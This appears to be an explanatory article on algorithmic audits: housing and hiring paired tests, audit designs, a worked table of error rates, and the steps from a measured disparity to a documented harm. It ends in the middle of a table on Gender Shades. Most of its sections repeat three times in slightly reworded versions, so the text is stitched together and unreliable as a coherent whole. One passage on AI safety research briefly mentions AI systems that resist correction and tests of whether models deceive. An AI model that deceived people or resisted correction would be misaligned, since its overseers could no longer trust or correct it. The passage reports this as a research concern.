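# Algorithmic audits and documented harms as evidence in AI ethics research

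## What is an algorithmic audit, and what counts as a documented harm?

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of an algorithmic system's behaviour against a stated standard. The system might rank search results, choose which job advert a person sees, match faces or score defendants for a court. The auditor might be the company that built the system, a firm it pays, or an outsider such as a university group or a newspaper. AI ethics researchers draw much of their evidence from audits and from records of harm that people have already suffered. Two audits are the usual models. Gender Shades (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial face-analysis software on women and men with lighter and darker skin. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict who will reoffend.

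An audit usually finds a disparity, which is a measured difference between groups in a system's errors, scores or decisions. A documented harm is damage to identifiable people that has occurred and is on record. Showing that a disparity has led to a documented harm takes further evidence, and much of the argument over audits is about whether anyone has provided it.

### From paired testers to computer programs

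The word "audit" and the method come from American research on racial discrimination. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace them to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations worked with researchers to assess the state of race relations. These groups did not yet have a civil rights statute to enforce, so they used figures to persuade people. Some discussed the results with the businesses they had tested.

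Housing groups were sending out testers in pairs by the 1950s. Turner and James (2015) explain in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* that two people, one white and one Black, present matched incomes and requirements and ask the same landlord or agent about the same kind of home. Each separately writes down what happened. Race is the only difference the agent can readily see. Gaddis (2017) explains in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences* that researchers don't simply ask landlords because people tend to give socially acceptable answers to survey questions about discrimination.

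The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) extended the method nationwide in 1977. According to HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979), about 300 white and 300 Black testers shopped in matched pairs for homes advertised for sale or rent in newspapers. They completed 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas and found widespread discrimination.

Researchers can count the results of paired tests in two ways. Suppose the white tester does better in 30 tests out of 100 and the Black tester in 12. The gross measure of discrimination is 30%, and the net measure, which subtracts the reverse cases, is 18%. The gross figure includes chance differences, such as when another customer takes the flat between the two visits. The net figure is too low if some agents really do favour minority customers. In its 2000 study, HUD ran a small number of tests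 with three visitors, two of them of the same race, to see how often treatment differed for non-racial reasons. Turner and James conclude from this that most of the cases favouring minority testers, perhaps all of them, were chance, and that the net figure is nearer the truth. Anyone who compares two users' search results has the same problem, because results also change for reasons unrelated to the user.

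To study hiring, researchers have also used written résumés instead of in-person testers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent matched résumés to more than 1,300 employers in Boston and Chicago, some under names such as Emily and some under names such as Lakisha. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more positive responses. Pager's *The Use of Field Experiments for Studies of Employment Discrimination* (2007) explains that this design supports a causal claim because researchers assign race to the résumés at random, so any remaining differences between them cannot be systematically related to race. She also reports the main objection, that distinctively Black names may also signal social class. Callbacks are also only one stage of hiring. Of more than 100 hiring audits that Lincoln Quillian and colleagues analysed, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and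 Vecchione and colleagues note substantial further discrimination after the callback.

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) brought audits into computing with *Auditing Algorithms*. They opened with SABRE, the reservation system American Airlines used to sell its own and other airlines' tickets, which put American's flights at the top of the screen. The airline's president told Congress that the company had built the system for this preferential display. To detect such practices from outside, Sandvig and colleagues proposed five designs. An auditor can read the code, ask users what they see, send a platform repeated automated queries (scraping), write programs that pose as users (sock puppets), or pay or recruit real people to carry out set tasks.

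The sock puppet audit descends most directly from paired testing. Both control the input, keep the decision-maker unaware of the test, and compare two applicants who differ in one respect. Scraping and user surveys lack random assignment, and Sandvig and colleagues concede that this makes causes hard to establish. A poor neighbourhood, for example, may receive worse search results for many reasons. Housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was across many landlords, whereas algorithm auditors generally target one company. This makes their work closer to investigative journalism and gives the company a strong reason to resist.

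Algorithm auditors also lacked the legal protection that housing testers had, at least at first. The US Supreme Court had accepted housing testers, but a researcher who ran sock puppets in 2014 risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking statute. Vecchione and colleagues most regret the loss of partnership with the people who face discrimination, though social scientists had largely let that partnership lapse before computer scientists adopted the method. Sandvig and colleagues trace the audit study to government economists in the 1970s and omit the community groups.

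### Who runs the audit, and what the auditor can reach

People now apply the word "audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm, so it matters who did the testing. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) insist that a company's own staff can audit its system only if they work independently of the engineers who built it. They call auditors internal if they have a contract with the company they audit, and external otherwise. By that definition, the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires are internal.

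Three kinds of audit are common, and each has a weakness. Developers who audit their own systems have the best access but the least reason to publish bad results. Firms hired by the developer work within the scope the client allows. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) recount in *Making Algorithms Public* that an outside firm engaged by the hiring-software company HireVue reported no bias, but that HireVue kept its most disputed features out of the audit, including its analysis of applicants' faces. Independent auditors choose their own questions but struggle to get data, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may retaliate against them.

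Most outsiders can see only an algorithm's inputs and outputs. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, consider audits against a precise rule, such as a requirement that a flight-search site list cheaper flights first. One counterexample proves a breach, but finding none is much weaker evidence of compliance, because the auditor can run perhaps a few hundred queries and the possible inputs are practically endless. If 300 randomly drawn queries reveal no breaches, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 1%, but a site that answers a million such queries a day could still break the rule nearly 10,000 times.

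Access to a system's internals helps auditors, sometimes decisively. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, describes how Matthews and colleagues examined the code of a forensic DNA program in New York City. A supposedly minor change had made the program discard data, and it then excluded more people who had contributed to a DNA sample and included more who had not. But code alone may settle little. In 2014 most of the code of the discussion site Reddit was public, yet Sandvig and colleagues pointed out that expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of its ranking formula did. The investigators worked partly by running data through the formula and examining the results, which is also an output test. Only four of the 62 audits Bandy reviewed worked from code.

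### The rates that auditors compare

In an invented example, a program flags rental applicants it predicts will miss a payment. To test it, landlords ignore the flags for a year, let flats to all 200 applicants, and record who misses a payment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, missed a payment | 40 | 16 |
| Not flagged, missed a payment | 10 | 4 |
| Flagged, paid on time | 10 | 16 |
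| Not flagged, paid on time | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Five rates come out of this table.

- The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group. Here it is 50% in group A (50 of 100) and 20% in group B (20 of 100).
- The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks out: 50% in A and 32% in B. In hiring, selection is good news for the applicant. Here it is bad news.
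- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags. In A that is 10 of the 50 who paid on time, in B 16 of the 80 who did, so 20% in both.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag: 10 of 50 in A and 4 of 20 in B, again 20% in both.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. It is 80% in A (40 of 50) and 50% in B (16 of 32).

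An auditor who compared only the two error rates would find no disparity between the groups. An auditor who looked at the people flagged would find that half of those in group B pay their rent on time, compared with a fifth of those in group A. Both findings would be correct, so the standard has to specify which rate to compare. That choice is partly a judgement about which mistake matters most and to whom.

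The example also assumes that the landlords let to everyone, which rarely happens. Normally they would turn the flagged applicants away, and nobody would learn how many of them would have paid. This is why it is often impossible to compute a false positive rate from a system's ordinary records.

### From a disparity to a harm

If the program treats group B worse on a rate that everyone agrees matters, a claim that it harms people can rest on four levels of evidence, each more demanding than the last.

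1. A disparity on a test set. An auditor runs the program on cases gathered for the purpose, and the groups' rates differ.
2. A disparity in a deployed system. The rates differ for real applicants, under the settings and habits of the landlords who use the program.
3. Harm to identified people. Particular applicants lose a home or money, and a complaint, court file or news report records it.
4. Harm shown to be caused by the system. There is evidence that those applicants would have fared better had the landlords not used the program.

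An audit's result can depend heavily on how closely the test matches actual use, as in a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition product that Vecchione and colleagues retell. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, ran photographs of members of Congress against police mugshots, and the product wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80% confidence, when the company recommends 99% for public-safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting, and so probably what users would have. Vecchione and colleagues favour testing under actual conditions. I think that requires more than using the default setting, because they also cite research showing that police departments have fed composite sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes into such systems, which neither side's test allowed for.

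## What is an algorithmic audit, and what counts as a documented harm?

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of an algorithmic system's behaviour against a stated standard. The system might rank search results, choose which job adverts a person sees, match faces or score defendants for a court. The auditor might be the company that built the system, a firm it pays, or an outsider such as a university group or a newspaper. AI ethics researchers rely heavily on audits as evidence, along with records of harm that people have already suffered. Two audits are the usual models. Gender Shades (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial face-analysis software on women and men with lighter and darker skin. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict who will reoffend.

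The usual result of an audit is a disparity, meaning a measured difference between groups in a system's errors, scores or decisions. A documented harm is damage to identifiable people that has occurred and is on record. Showing that a disparity has led to such harm takes further evidence, and much of the argument over audits is about whether anyone has supplied it.

### From paired testers to computer programs

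The word "audit" and the method it names come from American research on racial discrimination. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces both to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations worked with researchers to assess the state of race relations. These groups did not yet have a civil rights statute to enforce, so they relied on figures to persuade people. Some discussed the results with the businesses they had tested.

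Housing groups were sending out testers in pairs by the 1950s. In the procedure described in *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015), a white tester and a Black tester present matched incomes and requirements and ask the same landlord or agent about the same kind of home. Each separately writes down what happened. Race is the only difference the agent can readily see. Testers are used instead of landlord surveys because survey questions about discrimination tend to draw socially acceptable answers (Gaddis, 2017, *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*).

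The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) extended the method nationwide in 1977. According to HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979), about 300 white and 300 Black testers shopped in matched pairs for homes advertised for sale or rent in newspapers. Turner and James put the total at 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas, and the results showed widespread discrimination.

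Researchers can measure discrimination from paired tests in two ways. Suppose the white tester does better in 30 tests out of 100 and the Black tester does better in 12. The gross measure is 30%, and the net measure, which subtracts the reverse cases, is 18%. The gross figure includes chance differences, such as when another customer takes the flat between the two visits. The net figure is too low if some agents favour minority customers. In its 2000 study, HUD ran a small number of tests with three visits, two of them by testers of the same race, to see how often treatment differed for reasons other than race. Turner and James conclude that most, perhaps all, of the cases favouring minority testers were due to chance, and that the net figure is nearer the truth. Comparisons of two users' search results have the same problem, because results also vary for reasons unrelated to the user.

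Some hiring audits send résumés instead of human testers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent matched résumés to more than 1,300 employers in Boston and Chicago, using white-sounding names such as Emily and distinctively Black names such as Lakisha. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more positive responses. Pager (2007), in *The Use of Field Experiments for Studies of Employment Discrimination*, explains that this design supports a causal claim because researchers assign race to the résumés at random, so other differences between them should not correlate with race. She also reports the common objection that distinctively Black names may signal social class as well. A callback is also only one stage of hiring. Of more than 100 hiring audits that Lincoln Quillian and colleagues analysed, only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and Vecchione and colleagues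 note that substantial further discrimination turned up after the callback.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) extended audits to computing. It opens with SABRE, the reservation system through which American Airlines sold its own and other airlines' tickets, and which tended to put American's flights at the top of the screen. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was why the airline had built the system. Sandvig and colleagues proposed five designs for detecting such practices from outside. An auditor can read the code, ask users what they see, send a platform repeated automated queries (scraping), write programs that pose as users (sock puppets), or recruit real people to carry out set tasks.

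The sock puppet audit is the closest to paired testing. It keeps the controlled input, the decision-maker who does not know about the test, and the comparison between two applicants who differ in one respect. Scraping and user surveys lack random assignment, and Sandvig and colleagues concede that this makes causes hard to establish. Poorer users, for example, may receive worse search results for many reasons. Housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was across many landlords, and no individual landlord mattered to them. Algorithm audits generally examine one company, which makes them more like investigative journalism and gives the company a strong reason to resist.

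Algorithmic audits also lacked, at least at first, the legal protection that housing audits had. The US Supreme Court had accepted housing testers, but a researcher who ran sock puppets in 2014 risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law. Vecchione and colleagues are most concerned about the loss of partnership with the people who face discrimination, though social scientists had largely let that partnership lapse before computer scientists adopted the method. Sandvig and colleagues trace the audit study to government economists in the 1970s and leave out the community groups.

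### Who runs the audit, and what the auditor can reach

People now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an "audit", so it matters who did the testing. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, insist that auditors be independent, so a company's own staff can audit its system only if they work apart from the engineers who built it. They call auditors internal if they have a contract with the company under audit, and external otherwise. By that definition, even the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires are internal.

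Developers who audit their own systems have the best access and the least reason to publish unfavorable results. A hired firm works within whatever scope the client allows. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) describes how the hiring-software company HireVue engaged an outside firm, which reported no bias, but kept its most disputed features out of the audit, including the analysis of applicants' faces. Independent auditors choose their own questions but struggle to get data, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may retaliate against them.

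Most outsiders can see only an algorithm's inputs and outputs. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, consider audits against a precise rule, such as one requiring a flight-search site to list cheaper flights first. One counterexample proves a breach, but finding none proves much less, because the auditor can run perhaps a few hundred queries and the possible inputs are practically endless. If 300 randomly drawn queries reveal no breach, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of breaches is below about 1%. A site that answers a million such queries a day could still break the rule on nearly 10,000 of them.

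Access to a system's internals helps auditors, sometimes decisively. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, describes how Matthews and colleagues examined the code of a forensic DNA program in New York City. A supposedly minor change had led the program to discard data, and it then excluded more people who had contributed to a DNA sample and included more who had not. But code alone may not make clear what a system does. Reddit, the discussion site, had published most of its code by 2014, yet Sandvig and colleagues report that expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of its ranking formula did. One of the programmers' main tactics was to run data through the formula and look at the results, which is also a test of outputs. Only four of the 62 audits Bandy reviewed worked from code.

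### The rates that auditors compare

In an invented example, a program flags flat applicants it predicts will miss a rent payment. To test the program, landlords ignore the flags for a year, rent flats to all 200 applicants, and record who misses a payment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, missed a payment | 40 | 16 |
| Not flagged, missed a payment | 10 | 4 |
| Flagged, paid on time | 10 | 16 |
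| Not flagged, paid on time | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Five rates come out of this table.

- The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group. Here it is 50% in group A (50 of 100) and 20% in group B (20 of 100).
- The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks out: 50% in A and 32% in B. In hiring, selection is good news for the applicant. Here it is bad news.
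- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags. In A that is 10 of the 50 who paid on time, in B 16 of the 80 who did, so 20% in both.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag: 10 of 50 in A and 4 of 20 in B, again 20% in both.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. It is 80% in A (40 of 50) and 50% in B (16 of 32).

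An auditor who compared only the two error rates would report no disparity. Another auditor, who looked at the flagged people, would report that half of those in group B pay their rent on time, compared with a fifth of those in group A. Both counts would be correct, so the standard has to specify which rate to compare, and that choice is partly a judgement about which mistake matters most and to whom.

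The example also assumes that the landlords let to everyone, which rarely happens. Normally they would turn the flagged applicants away, and nobody would learn how many of them would have paid, so an auditor often cannot compute a false positive rate from a system's ordinary records.

### From a disparity to a harm

If the program treats group B worse on a rate that everyone agrees matters, a claim that it harms people can rest on evidence at any of four steps.

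1. A disparity on a test set. An auditor runs the program on a prepared collection of cases, and the groups' rates differ.
2. A disparity in a deployed system. The rates differ for real applicants, under the settings and habits of the landlords who use the program.
3. Harm to identified people. Particular applicants lose a home or money, and a complaint, court file or news report records it.
4. Harm that the system demonstrably caused. Those applicants would have fared better had the landlords not used the program, and there is evidence for this.

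Vecchione and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a test of Amazon's face-recognition product reflected actual use. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, used the product to compare members of Congress with police mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80% confidence, when the company recommends 99% for public-safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting, so probably the one users would have. Actual use may be worse than a test at either setting would suggest, since police departments have also run composite sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes through such systems.

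Causation is harder still to establish, because a person usually sees the score and then makes the decision. Vecchione and colleagues cite work by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges follow the recommendations of risk-assessment tools inconsistently. Likewise, a landlord might have rejected the same applicant on a hunch, without the score. The paired test isolates only the effect of race, by comparing an applicant with an otherwise identical applicant of another race. To isolate the effect of the program, someone has to compare landlords who use it with landlords who don't, and the result could favour the program.

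Evidence need not arrive in this order. A wrongful arrest can reach the newspapers before anyone has measured an error rate.

### What audits have covered

Bandy screened some 500 papers, nearly all of them academic, and kept 62 that tested a public-facing system for problematic behaviour. He sorted them by main concern. Twenty-nine dealt with distortion, where a system presents media that misrepresents the underlying reality. Another 21 dealt with discrimination, seven with misjudgement (wrong predictions or classifications), and five with exploitation, meaning improper use of personal information or other people's content. The categories overlap, and a second coder at first agreed with him only moderately, so the proportions are rough.

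Twenty-five of the audits examined search engines, 12 examined advertising and eight examined recommendation systems. Four examined criminal justice, and ProPublica's COMPAS analysis is not among them. I think convenience influenced these numbers.

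## What is an algorithmic audit, and what counts as a documented harm?

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of an algorithmic system's behaviour against a stated standard. The system might rank search results, choose which job advert a person sees, match faces or score defendants for a court. The auditor might be the company that built it, a firm paid by that company, or an outsider such as a university group or a newspaper. AI ethics researchers rely heavily on audits and on records of harm that people have already suffered. Two audits are the usual models. In Gender Shades (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis software on women and men with lighter and darker skin. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict who will reoffend.

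An audit usually finds a disparity, which is a measured difference between groups in a system's errors, scores or decisions. A documented harm is recorded damage that identifiable people have suffered. Showing that a disparity has led to such harm takes further evidence, and much of the argument over audits is about whether anyone has supplied it.

### From paired testers to computer programs

The term "audit" and the method come from American research on racial discrimination. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, trace them to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations worked with researchers to assess the state of race relations. These groups did not yet have a civil rights statute to enforce, so they relied on figures to persuade people. Some returned to the businesses they had tested to discuss the results.

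Housing groups were sending out testers in pairs by the 1950s. *Discrimination as an Object of Measurement* (Turner and James, 2015) describes how two people, one white and one Black, present matched incomes and requirements and ask the same landlord or agent about the same kind of home. Each then separately records what happened. Race is the only difference the agent can readily see. Testers are used instead of surveys because, as Gaddis (2017) explains in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, people tend to give socially acceptable answers to survey questions about discrimination.

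The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) extended the method nationwide in 1977. According to HUD's *Measuring Racial Discrimination in American Housing Markets* (1979), about 300 white and 300 Black testers shopped in matched pairs for homes advertised for sale or rent in newspapers. Turner and James put the total at 3,264 paired tests in 40 metropolitan areas, and the results showed widespread discrimination.

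The results of paired tests can be counted in two ways. Suppose the white tester does better in 30 tests out of 100 and the Black tester does better in 12. The gross measure of discrimination is 30%, and the net measure, which subtracts the reverse cases, is 18%. The gross figure can be too high because it includes chance differences, such as when another customer takes the flat between the two visits. The net figure is too low if some agents do favour minority customers. In its 2000 study, HUD ran a small number of tests with three visits, two of them by testers of the same race, to see how often treatment differed for reasons other than race. Turner and James conclude that most, and perhaps all, of the cases favouring minority testers were due to chance, and that the net figure is nearer the truth. Comparing two users' search results raises the same problem, because results also vary for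 reasons unrelated to the user.

Some hiring audits use written applications instead of in-person testers. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent matched résumés to more than 1,300 employers in Boston and Chicago, some under names such as Emily and others under names such as Lakisha. The white-sounding names drew 50% more positive responses. Pager (2007), in *The Use of Field Experiments for Studies of Employment Discrimination*, explains that this design supports a causal claim because researchers assign race to the résumés at random, so any remaining differences between them should not correlate with race. She also reports the common objection that distinctively Black names may signal social class as well. Callbacks are also only one stage of hiring. Of more than 100 hiring audits that Lincoln Quillian and colleagues analysed, only 13 followed applicants through to a job offer,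 and Vecchione and colleagues note that substantial further discrimination was found after the callback.

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) brought the audit into computing. It opens with SABRE, the reservation system through which American Airlines sold its own and other airlines' tickets. SABRE often put American's flights at the top of the screen, and American's president told Congress that this preferential display was why the airline had built the system. Sandvig and colleagues proposed five designs for detecting such practices from outside. An auditor can read the code, ask users what they see, send a platform repeated automated queries (scraping), write programs that pose as users (sock puppets), or recruit real people to carry out set tasks.

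The sock puppet audit descends most directly from paired testing. It keeps the controlled input, the decision-maker who does not know about the test, and the comparison between two applicants who differ in one respect. Scraping and user surveys drop the random assignment, and Sandvig and colleagues concede that this makes causes hard to establish, because poorer users may receive worse search results for many reasons. Housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually, whereas an algorithm audit generally targets one company. This makes it closer to investigative journalism and gives the company a strong reason to resist.

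Algorithmic audits also lost legal protection, at least at first. The US Supreme Court had accepted housing testers, but a researcher who ran sock puppets in 2014 risked prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking statute. Vecchione and colleagues put more emphasis on the loss of partnership with the people who face discrimination, though social scientists had largely let that partnership lapse before computer scientists adopted the method. Sandvig and colleagues trace the audit study to government economists in the 1970s and leave out the community groups.

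### Who runs the audit, and what the auditor can reach

People now call almost any empirical study of an algorithm an "audit", so it matters who did the testing. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, insist that auditors be independent, so a company's own staff can audit its system only if they work separately from the engineers who built it. The paper defines auditors as internal if they have a contract with the company being audited, and external if not. By that definition, even the "independent auditors" that the European Union's Digital Services Act requires are internal.

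Developers who audit their own systems have the best access and the least reason to publish bad results. A hired firm can examine only what the client allows. According to Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) in *Making Algorithms Public*, the hiring-software company HireVue engaged an outside firm, which reported no bias, but HireVue kept its most disputed features out of the audit, including the analysis of applicants' faces. Independent auditors choose their own questions but struggle to get data, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may retaliate against them.

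Most outsiders can see only an algorithm's inputs and outputs. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) examines audits against a precise rule, such as a requirement that a flight-search site list cheaper flights first. A single counterexample proves a breach, but finding none is much weaker evidence of compliance, because the auditor can run perhaps a few hundred queries and the possible inputs are practically endless. If 300 randomly drawn queries show no breach, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the breach rate is below about 1%. A site that answers a million such queries a day could still break the rule in nearly 10,000 of them.

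Access to a system's internals helps auditors, sometimes decisively. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) describes how Matthews and colleagues examined the code of a forensic DNA program in New York City. A supposedly minor change had led the program to discard data, and it then excluded more people who had contributed to a DNA sample and included more who had not. But code alone may reveal little about how a system behaves. Reddit had published most of its code by 2014, and Sandvig and colleagues point out that expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of its ranking formula did. One of the programmers' main tactics was to run data through the formula and look at the results, which is also an output test. Of the 62 audits Bandy reviewed, only four worked from code.

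### The rates that auditors compare

In an invented example, a program predicts which applicants for a flat will miss a rent payment and flags them. To test it, landlords ignore the flags for a year, rent flats to all 200 applicants, and record who misses a payment.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, missed a payment | 40 | 16 |
| Not flagged, missed a payment | 10 | 4 |
| Flagged, paid on time | 10 | 16 |
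| Not flagged, paid on time | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Five rates come out of this table.

- The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group. Here it is 50% in group A (50 of 100) and 20% in group B (20 of 100).
- The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks out: 50% in A and 32% in B. In hiring, selection is good news for the applicant. Here it is bad news.
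- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags. In A that is 10 of the 50 who paid on time, in B 16 of the 80 who did, so 20% in both.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system fails to flag: 10 of 50 in A and 4 of 20 in B, again 20% in both.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. It is 80% in A (40 of 50) and 50% in B (16 of 32).

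An auditor who compared only the two error rates would report no disparity. Another, who looked at the flagged people, would report that half of those in group B pay their rent on time, compared with a fifth of those in group A. Both would have counted correctly, so the standard has to specify which rate to use, and that choice is partly a judgement about which mistake matters most and to whom.

The example also assumes that the landlords let to everyone, which rarely happens. Normally they would turn the flagged applicants away, and nobody would learn how many of them would have paid. An auditor therefore often cannot compute a false positive rate from a system's ordinary records.

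### From a disparity to a harm

If the program treats group B worse on a rate that everyone agrees matters, a claim that it harms people can be based on evidence at any of four steps.

1. A disparity on a test set. An auditor runs the program on a prepared collection of cases, and the groups' rates differ.
2. A disparity in a deployed system. The rates differ for real applicants, under the settings and habits of the landlords who use the program.
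3. Harm to identified people. Particular applicants lose a home or money, and a complaint, court file or news report records it.
4. Harm that the system demonstrably caused. There is evidence that those applicants would have fared better had the landlords not used the program.

Vecchione and colleagues describe a dispute over whether a test of Amazon's face-recognition product reflected its actual use. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights organisation, used the product to compare members of Congress with police mugshots, and it wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon objected that the ACLU had accepted matches at 80% confidence, while the company recommends 99% for public-safety work. The ACLU replied that 80% was the default setting, so users would probably be using it. Results in practice may be worse than either figure implies, because police departments have also fed composite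 sketches and photographs of celebrity lookalikes into face-recognition systems.

Causation is harder still to establish, because a person usually sees the score and then makes the decision. Vecchione and colleagues cite work by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that judges follow the recommendations of risk-assessment tools inconsistently. Likewise, a landlord might have rejected the same applicant on a hunch without the program. The paired test compares an applicant with an otherwise similar applicant of another race, so it isolates the effect of race rather than the effect of the program. Isolating the program's effect requires comparing landlords who use it with landlords who don't, and the result could favour the program.

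Evidence need not arrive in this order. A wrongful arrest can reach the newspapers before anyone has measured an error rate.

### What audits have covered

Bandy screened about 500 papers, kept 62 that tested a public-facing system for problematic behaviour, and sorted them by main concern. Twenty-nine were about distortion, where a system presents media in a way that misrepresents an underlying reality. Another 21 were about discrimination, seven about misjudgement (incorrect predictions or classifications), and five about exploitation (improper use of personal information or other people's content). The categories overlap, and a second coder at first agreed with him only moderately, so the proportions are rough.

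Of the audits, 25 examined search engines, 12 advertising, eight recommendation systems and four criminal justice. The four do not include ProPublica's COMPAS analysis. Convenience probably shaped these numbers, because anyone can query a search engine but few people can query a court's scoring tool. Not all the audits found problems, and those that looked for "echo chambers", in which personalised results keep showing people views they already hold, mostly did not find them.

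Bandy concludes that the 62 studies give substantial evidence of public harms in real systems. That holds under his definition, which counts behaviour as problematic if it causes harm or potential harm, a looser test than damage to identifiable people. In one of the audits, Asplund and colleagues built sock puppets, programs that browsed as white or African American users. The programs browsing as white users saw more housing adverts, and those browsing as African American users saw more adverts for predatory rent-to-own schemes. This is good evidence of a disparity in a deployed system, but because the users were programs, the audit could not identify anyone who had signed a bad contract.

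### Two research communities

AI ethics draws on computer science, law, social science, journalism and activism. Its main academic conferences include FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society). Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic papers on auditing from 2018 to 2022, most of them from computing conferences. AI ethics researchers usually offer evidence about systems already in use: measured disparities, case histories, studies of training data, and sometimes workshops with affected people, such as families whom child-welfare algorithms have scored. *Auditing AI* (Sandvig, Aidinoff and colleagues, 2026), a book for general readers, is based on cases of this kind, including false arrests after face-recognition systems misidentified people with dark skin.

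AI safety researchers worry chiefly about severe harm from systems more capable than those most audits have examined. They ask whether such a system could help someone build a weapon, or pursue aims its developers never intended and resist correction. Many of them work at the companies that build the largest models, at government institutes or at non-profit laboratories. Few of the harms they fear have happened, so they start from a threat model, an explicit account of how a harm could come about, and then test its parts. They measure whether a model has a dangerous capability. They run uplift experiments, which measure how much access to an AI system raises a person's success at a harmful task, compared with access to other resources. They also place models in contrived situations to see whether the models deceive. The communities overlap, and Birhane and colleagues note that some audits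 of language models take their method from security testing.

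## What did Gender Shades measure, and has the finding held up?

In April and May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament through three commercial services that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's. They reported in *Gender Shades* (2018) that the services mislabelled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the gaps at the same companies were much smaller. Researchers still disagree about what caused the original gaps. People often cite the study as evidence about software that identifies suspects, which Buolamwini and Gebru didn't test.

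### The photographs and the classifiers

Comparing error rates by skin type requires enough photographs of people of each type, which the standard collections didn't have. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the people in two of these collections and found that 79.6% of those in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a program that mislabelled all of them and nobody else would still have been 95.6% accurate.

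Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits on parliamentary websites. They wanted many women and a wide range of skin types, so they picked countries that rank high for women's share of seats: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa in Africa, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden in northern Europe. Official portraits make an easy test because the sitters cooperate and the lighting is steady, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

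Buolamwini and Gebru recorded skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of skin tones. A dermatologist assigned each person's final type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin-cancer risk. They grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", partly because someone judging from a photograph can easily be off by one type. They took gender from names, titles such as Ms, and appearance. They used only two gender categories because the services returned only "male" or "female", and they acknowledged that this leaves out transgender identities.

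The services came from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. A developer sends a photograph to such a service over the internet and gets a label back. None of the companies disclosed its training data or gave accuracy figures on existing gender benchmarks in its documentation.

### Errors by group

These are the shares of each group that the services mislabelled. The head counts follow from the percentages in the paper.

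| Group | People | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
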